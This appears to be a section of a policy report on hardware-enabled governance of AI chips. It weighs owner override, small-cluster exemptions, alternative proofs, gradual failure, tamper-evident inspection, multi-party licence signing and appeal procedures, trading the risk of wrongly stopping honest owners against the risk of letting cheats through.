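An owner who can only switch attestation off still loses access to every service that demands it. Schoen (2003), in *Trusted Computing*, therefore proposed "owner override", which lets owners decide what their computers attest to. A person at the computer with the owner's credentials could make it sign a statement describing software it was not running. Malware could not do this, so a bank could still detect that a virus had altered a customer's browser, but not that the customer had deliberately chosen a different one. Schoen compared owner override to an existing practice, in which people whose bank "required" Microsoft's browser set their own to identify itself as Microsoft's.

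Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a blog post from the same year, agreed that the change would remove most of the loss of control and keep most of the security. The change would also have solved the GrapheneOS users' problem by letting their phones attest to a system the bank accepted.

Schoen acknowledged that owner override would make some new uses impossible. Game companies would be unable to use attestation to stop cheating, and research projects that borrow volunteers' computers would be unable to be sure that the volunteers returned honest results. He thought owner override was worth losing these uses, partly because ordinary PCs had never supported them.

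The drawback is much greater for AI chips, because the proposed rules are meant to constrain the owner. A developer that had trained a model with 4 × 10^25 operations could have its chips attest to 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. A smuggler could remove the licence check and have the chips attest that it was still there. Requiring someone to be physically present would stop a remote hacker, but not an owner whose staff work in the data centre.

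Owner override also protects only owners. A university that rents chips from a cloud provider relies on attestation to show that the provider cannot read its data. If the provider could override the attestation, it could switch off the protection and have the chips report that it was still on.

A weaker form of override would let the owner choose the software but not falsify the report. Android hardware already allows this when it reports a "SelfSigned" system. On an AI chip, this override could let an owner keep old hardware running after the manufacturer ended support. But the owner could also install firmware that leaves out the licence check, so the override would still defeat an off-switch that depended on firmware.

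FlexHEG's guarantee processor might avoid that problem, because in one design by Petrie and Aarne it does not need to trust what happens inside the AI chip. The owner could then, in principle, run any firmware on the AI chip while the guarantee processor enforced the rule. This would help people who want open-source drivers, but not an owner whom the rule itself wrongly excludes.

### Covering fewer machines

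The simplest way to avoid refusing harmless users is not to check them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) propose five guardrails, one of which is to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing from governance. They estimated that renting enough cloud computing for 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million, far more than a university laboratory could spend.

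A chip could apply such an exemption itself. In a proposal by Petrie and colleagues, a FlexHEG device would allow any computation after confirming that it belonged to a small cluster with little bandwidth to the outside world. They argue that restricting smaller jobs would be mostly futile because malicious users can always find some unrestricted hardware. The exemption could also let small clusters keep running when a licence expires. If the limit were 256 chips, the weather laboratory from the earlier examples could keep its 64 chips running through any outage at the licensing authority.

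Authorities could also permanently approve particular jobs, such as a widely used simulation, by signing them. They could not withdraw that approval, so they would have to be very sure about any AI model before signing it.

Mistakes in a permanent exemption are hard to correct. Owners who benefit from a mistake have no reason to install the fix, and a device that could force them to install it could also remove the exemption. Petrie and Aarne add that a generous exemption would weaken the rule, while a very strict one would protect almost no one.

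Besides narrowing what a rule covers, regulators can limit its effects by having chips report problems instead of shutting down. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip used only for verification gives a government no new power to stop anyone. The drawback is that officials can act only after the event. Sastry and colleagues would reserve advance controls for harms so large that nobody could compensate for them afterwards, which seems sensible.

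If California's age-signal law had included a size threshold exempting operating systems with few users, MidnightBSD would have had no reason to bar Californians, but children using those systems would not have had the law's protection.

### Accepting more than one proof

Every extra condition in an admission check adds a way to refuse an honest user. Accepting alternatives has the opposite effect:

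*accept = (proof A valid) OR (proof B valid) OR (proof C valid)*

Suppose an owner needs to pass only one of three proofs, and the results are independent. An honest owner with a 5% chance of failing each proof has a one in 8,000 chance (0.05^3) of failing all three. But a cheat with a 5% chance of beating each proof has about a one in seven chance (1 − 0.95^3) of beating at least one.

The owner's chances will be worse than this if one problem affects several proofs. A laboratory with a poor internet connection could fail both a timed location check and an online attestation. At least one alternative should therefore work offline, such as an inspector's visit or a licence delivered on a storage device. Petrie and Aarne also suggest data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. A disconnected site could receive licences through one without letting its own data out by the same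 route.

Having several verifiers would help when one keeps a poor list. Gomes proposes open standards for attestation so no single company controls the checks, although manufacturers could still patent their own designs. Petrie and colleagues suggest that chips could accept location checks from landmarks in several countries, so no single country could disable a chip by refusing to answer it.

A verifier that learns less about someone has fewer grounds for refusing them. A chip could ask a landmark for a timed reply without identifying itself, work out its own position and report only that it was in an allowed area. The landmark's operator could not then single out a laboratory unless it refused all anonymous requests. Sastry and colleagues suggest that a regulator might need to receive only one bit of information, showing whether a computation complied. Privacy Pass does something similar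 for website visitors. But with so little information, a regulator would find it harder to investigate a suspicious result or correct a false one.

GrapheneOS users would have kept access to their banks' apps if the banks had accepted either Google's verdict or the phone's own hardware attestation. To do this, each bank would have had to maintain a second list.

### When a check cannot be completed

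A chip that receives no new licence cannot detect whether the cause is an outage or a refusal. If it fails closed and shuts down, an outage cuts off authorised users, but if it fails open and keeps running, a refusal has no effect. A gradual response is a compromise. Gomes proposes that a missed compliance check should restrict what a chip can do but not immediately stop it.

Suppose a chip whose 30-day licence has expired runs at full speed for another 14 days, then at half speed for 30 days, and then stops. The weather laboratory is halfway through its licence when the authority goes offline for 40 days, so it has no valid licence for 25 days. It works at full speed for the first 14 and at half speed for the other 11, so it loses five and a half days of work. A thief who steals a chip with a new licence gets 30 days of work from the licence, 14 from the full-speed grace period and 15 from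 the half-speed period.

| Response to an expired licence | Work the laboratory loses | Work the thief gets |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | 25 days | 30 days |
| Grace period, then half speed | 5.5 days | 59 days |
| Keep running | None | Unlimited |

The gradual response reduces the laboratory's loss by more than three-quarters but nearly doubles the thief's gain. That trade-off is worth accepting if the thief has 64 chips, but not if an authority is trying to stop a dangerous training run on 100,000 chips, which could continue for up to 44 more days. Small clusters could therefore fail open (keep running) and very large ones fail closed (shut down).

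The response should also be reversible where possible. If Apple's "error 53" check had disabled only fingerprint recognition from the start, customers would have kept working phones. However, an attacker can try again on a chip that only locks itself, but not on one that destroys itself.

### Tamper evidence with inspection

Tamper evidence is a compromise between letting owners override a rule and destroying the chips of anyone who tries. The owner can open the enclosure but cannot hide having done so. CNAS considers this a promising and fairly feasible next step, and thinks it could be secure enough where inspectors can visit occasionally.

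A technician who opened an enclosure to replace a failed part would then break a seal instead of triggering a chip's destruction. The owner would report the repair, and an inspector would check the hardware and reseal it.

Inspectors would not need to examine every chip. If an owner has altered 100 of 10,000 chips and inspectors pick 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance falls to 26%. Random inspection is therefore good at catching large-scale cheating, which matters most for frontier training, but is likely to miss a few stolen or altered chips.

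Petrie and Aarne estimate that engineers could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras to AI data centres in one to three years, with two to ten person-years of work. That is much less than a fully tamper-proof enclosure would need. But they note that some seals used under nuclear treaties have reportedly failed to keep attackers out.

Tamper evidence also cannot guarantee that an owner will keep a promise about future use, because an owner who no longer cares about detection can break the seals openly and keep using the chips. Petrie and Aarne therefore think that guarantees about future use need an enclosure that disables the chip. Inspections also burden honest owners. A small laboratory has to spend staff time on each visit, and if a country refuses entry to inspectors, honest owners there cannot prove that their chips are intact.

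### Requiring several signatures

A single authority can make a mistake, fall under political pressure or lose its key. Multi-party authorisation divides its power. Petrie and Aarne give the procedure for a firmware update. The chip counts how many different authorised parties have validly signed the update, and accepts it if the count reaches the required number, *k*:

*accept = (valid signatures from different authorised parties ≥ k)*

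The same test could apply to licences. If five parties can sign and each renewal needs *k* signatures, the chip stops when 6 − *k* parties do not sign, whether they refuse or are absent. In the last column of the table, each party is assumed to be unavailable 5% of the time, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed to renew | Missing signatures that stop the chip | Captured parties who can keep a smuggler running | Renewals blocked by absence alone |
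|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.003% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2.3% |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 23% |

If a renewal needs three of five signatures, two captured parties cannot impose a shutdown, because the other three can still sign. But the renewal will fail if three parties are absent, even if nobody wants the chip to stop. If two captured parties refuse to sign, the other three must all be available, and about one renewal in seven will fail.

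#### Different thresholds for stopping and renewing

Stopping a chip that someone already depends on should need more agreement than keeping it running. If the parties wrongly stop the weather laboratory's chips, it starts losing work at once, whereas if they wrongly renew a smuggler's licence, they can refuse the next one 30 days later.

Requiring two signatures for renewal achieves this, because four of the five parties must then withhold their signatures to stop a chip. If two captured parties refused to sign, fewer than one renewal in a hundred would fail. However, two captured parties could also keep a smuggler's chips running indefinitely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the FlexHEG report, suggests that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough. Those states could then disable a chip only if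 they all agreed.

The opposite arrangement makes sense for exceptionally risky training runs, because mistakenly permitting one might be the error that nobody can undo. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would start such a run only after every party had signed, and compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons, which require more than one authorised person. They call the idea speculative and suited only to extreme cases. Each party could veto technical progress, and would need enough information to judge the run, which could expose trade secrets.

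#### Changing the rules

Rule changes could require an even higher threshold. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a basic arrangement in which all the approving states must sign a new set of rules. Each set expires after a limited time, but a majority can extend the current one if the states cannot agree on a replacement.

The extension prevents a kind of blackmail in which a state that has secretly defeated the controls on its own chips refuses to sign anything and waits for its rivals' chips to stop. But if a single state could grant an extension, it could agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for its own data centres. Requiring a majority to approve extensions makes that harder, though with only three approvers, any two could still threaten the third.

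Unanimity protects against rules aimed at one country. It also lets the state most willing to take risks decide whether any new restriction passes. Smaller states might have no signature of their own, although a group of them could share one.

The Windows update of August 2024 shows how requiring a second signature could help. If a Linux distributor had needed to co-sign the revocation of old bootloaders, it could have withheld its signature until its users had the replacements. Attackers could then have used the flaw in the old bootloaders for longer.

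#### Public logs and expiry dates

Outsiders can hold signers to account only if they can see what each one signed. Gomes wants a tamper-evident public log of every licence, attestation and enforcement action, open to independent auditors. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves a party approved something, but it is much harder to prove that the party did not secretly sign something else. That would probably require every copy of the signing key to stay inside hardware that records each use. Logs could also reveal who owns which chips, so the public version might have to leave out names.

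Gomes would also have rules expire on a set date unless the authorities renew them. Unlike an expired licence, which stops the chip, an expired rule would no longer restrict it. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. Regular expiry would have forced officials to renew or drop the unenforced export tiers of January 2025. However, a useful rule could lapse because a legislature was busy or deadlocked.

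A stricter option is a ratchet, which allows rules to become only more permissive. Designers could achieve this by making updates optional, since owners would install only those that helped them. But regulators would then be unable to respond to a new danger or make owners fix a security flaw.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

Even a well-designed system will refuse some honest owners, who need a quick way to reverse the decision. Sastry and colleagues recommend putting safeguards into law where possible, including public consultation on new rules, internal inspectors, consumer advocates within the regulator and court review. Gomes would give civil society groups the right to challenge decisions before independent review bodies, which could help owners who cannot afford a case of their own. It could also help foreign owners. Sastry and colleagues describe their procedural safeguards as domestic,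 and a laboratory in Kuala Lumpur may have little practical access to an American court.

An appeal is most useful if it ends before the chip stops. Suppose the authority must warn an owner 21 days before a licence expires if it intends to refuse renewal, and a reviewer must decide any appeal within 14 days of the warning. An owner who appeals promptly can keep working during the appeal and has a week left to make arrangements if it fails. A smuggler gets the same three weeks, which may be enough to sell the chips or finish a job. The authority could skip the warning in an emergency, but it would then need to hear the appeal soon after the shutdown.

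The notice should identify the condition that failed. A message such as "licence expired" or "serial number on revocation list" would let an honest owner find a clerical error within minutes and give a cheat almost no useful information. Giving reasons is riskier when a classifier has flagged a job, because a detailed explanation could help cheats avoid detection. A reviewer with access to the confidential evidence could examine those cases.

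Compensation for wrongful stops would give the authority a financial reason to avoid mistakes, but neither Sastry and colleagues' nor Gomes's list of safeguards includes it. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the authority would owe the weather laboratory $76,800 for wrongly stopping its 64 chips for 25 days. For a cluster of 100,000 chips, it would owe $4.8 million for a single day, which might make officials hesitate to stop a dangerous run. A cap on payments to the largest companies would reduce that risk while still protecting small owners.

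If customers had received 30 days' warning before the FCC removed their telephone companies from its database, an ordinary shop would have had time to move its number, but any illegal calls would have continued for another month.

### Rules tried in practice

Engineers and governments have used most of these ideas somewhere, but rarely against a chip's owner.

| Rule | Tried in practice | Only on paper for AI chips |
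|---|---|---|
| Owner override | Switching off secure boot on ordinary PCs | Letting owners choose what a chip attests to |
| Limited scope | Computing thresholds in reporting laws | A chip that exempts small clusters by itself |
| Alternative proofs | Android services that accept GrapheneOS's keys | Several independent verifiers for one chip |
| Gentler failure | Macs that open programs when Apple's server is unreachable | Gradual slowing after a licence expires |
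| Tamper evidence | Seals and cameras at nuclear sites | Sealed AI servers with regular inspections |
| Several signatures | Locks on nuclear weapons | Licences signed by several states |
| Public logs | Website certificates, which Chrome has required authorities to log since 2018 | A log of licences and refusals |
| Appeal | Court review of government decisions | A ruling before the chip stops |

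Protections have the strongest track record where the owner wants them to work. PC owners want to detect malware on their own machines, and most website owners want the public to know if an authority issues a false certificate in their name. Nuclear inspection is the closest match to AI chips because the inspected party may want to cheat. But nuclear inspectors count and track physical material, whereas a chip can switch from permitted to forbidden work without any visible change.

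CNAS proposes introducing on-chip controls in stages, starting in places where owners have little reason to attack them. It also recommends paying outsiders to find security flaws, beginning with a public prize for flaws in today's AI chips. Such tests would show how often attackers get through, but to learn how often the controls wrongly block honest owners, the organisers would also have to recruit laboratories with old hardware, poor connections and unusual programs, and count how many of their chips stop working.
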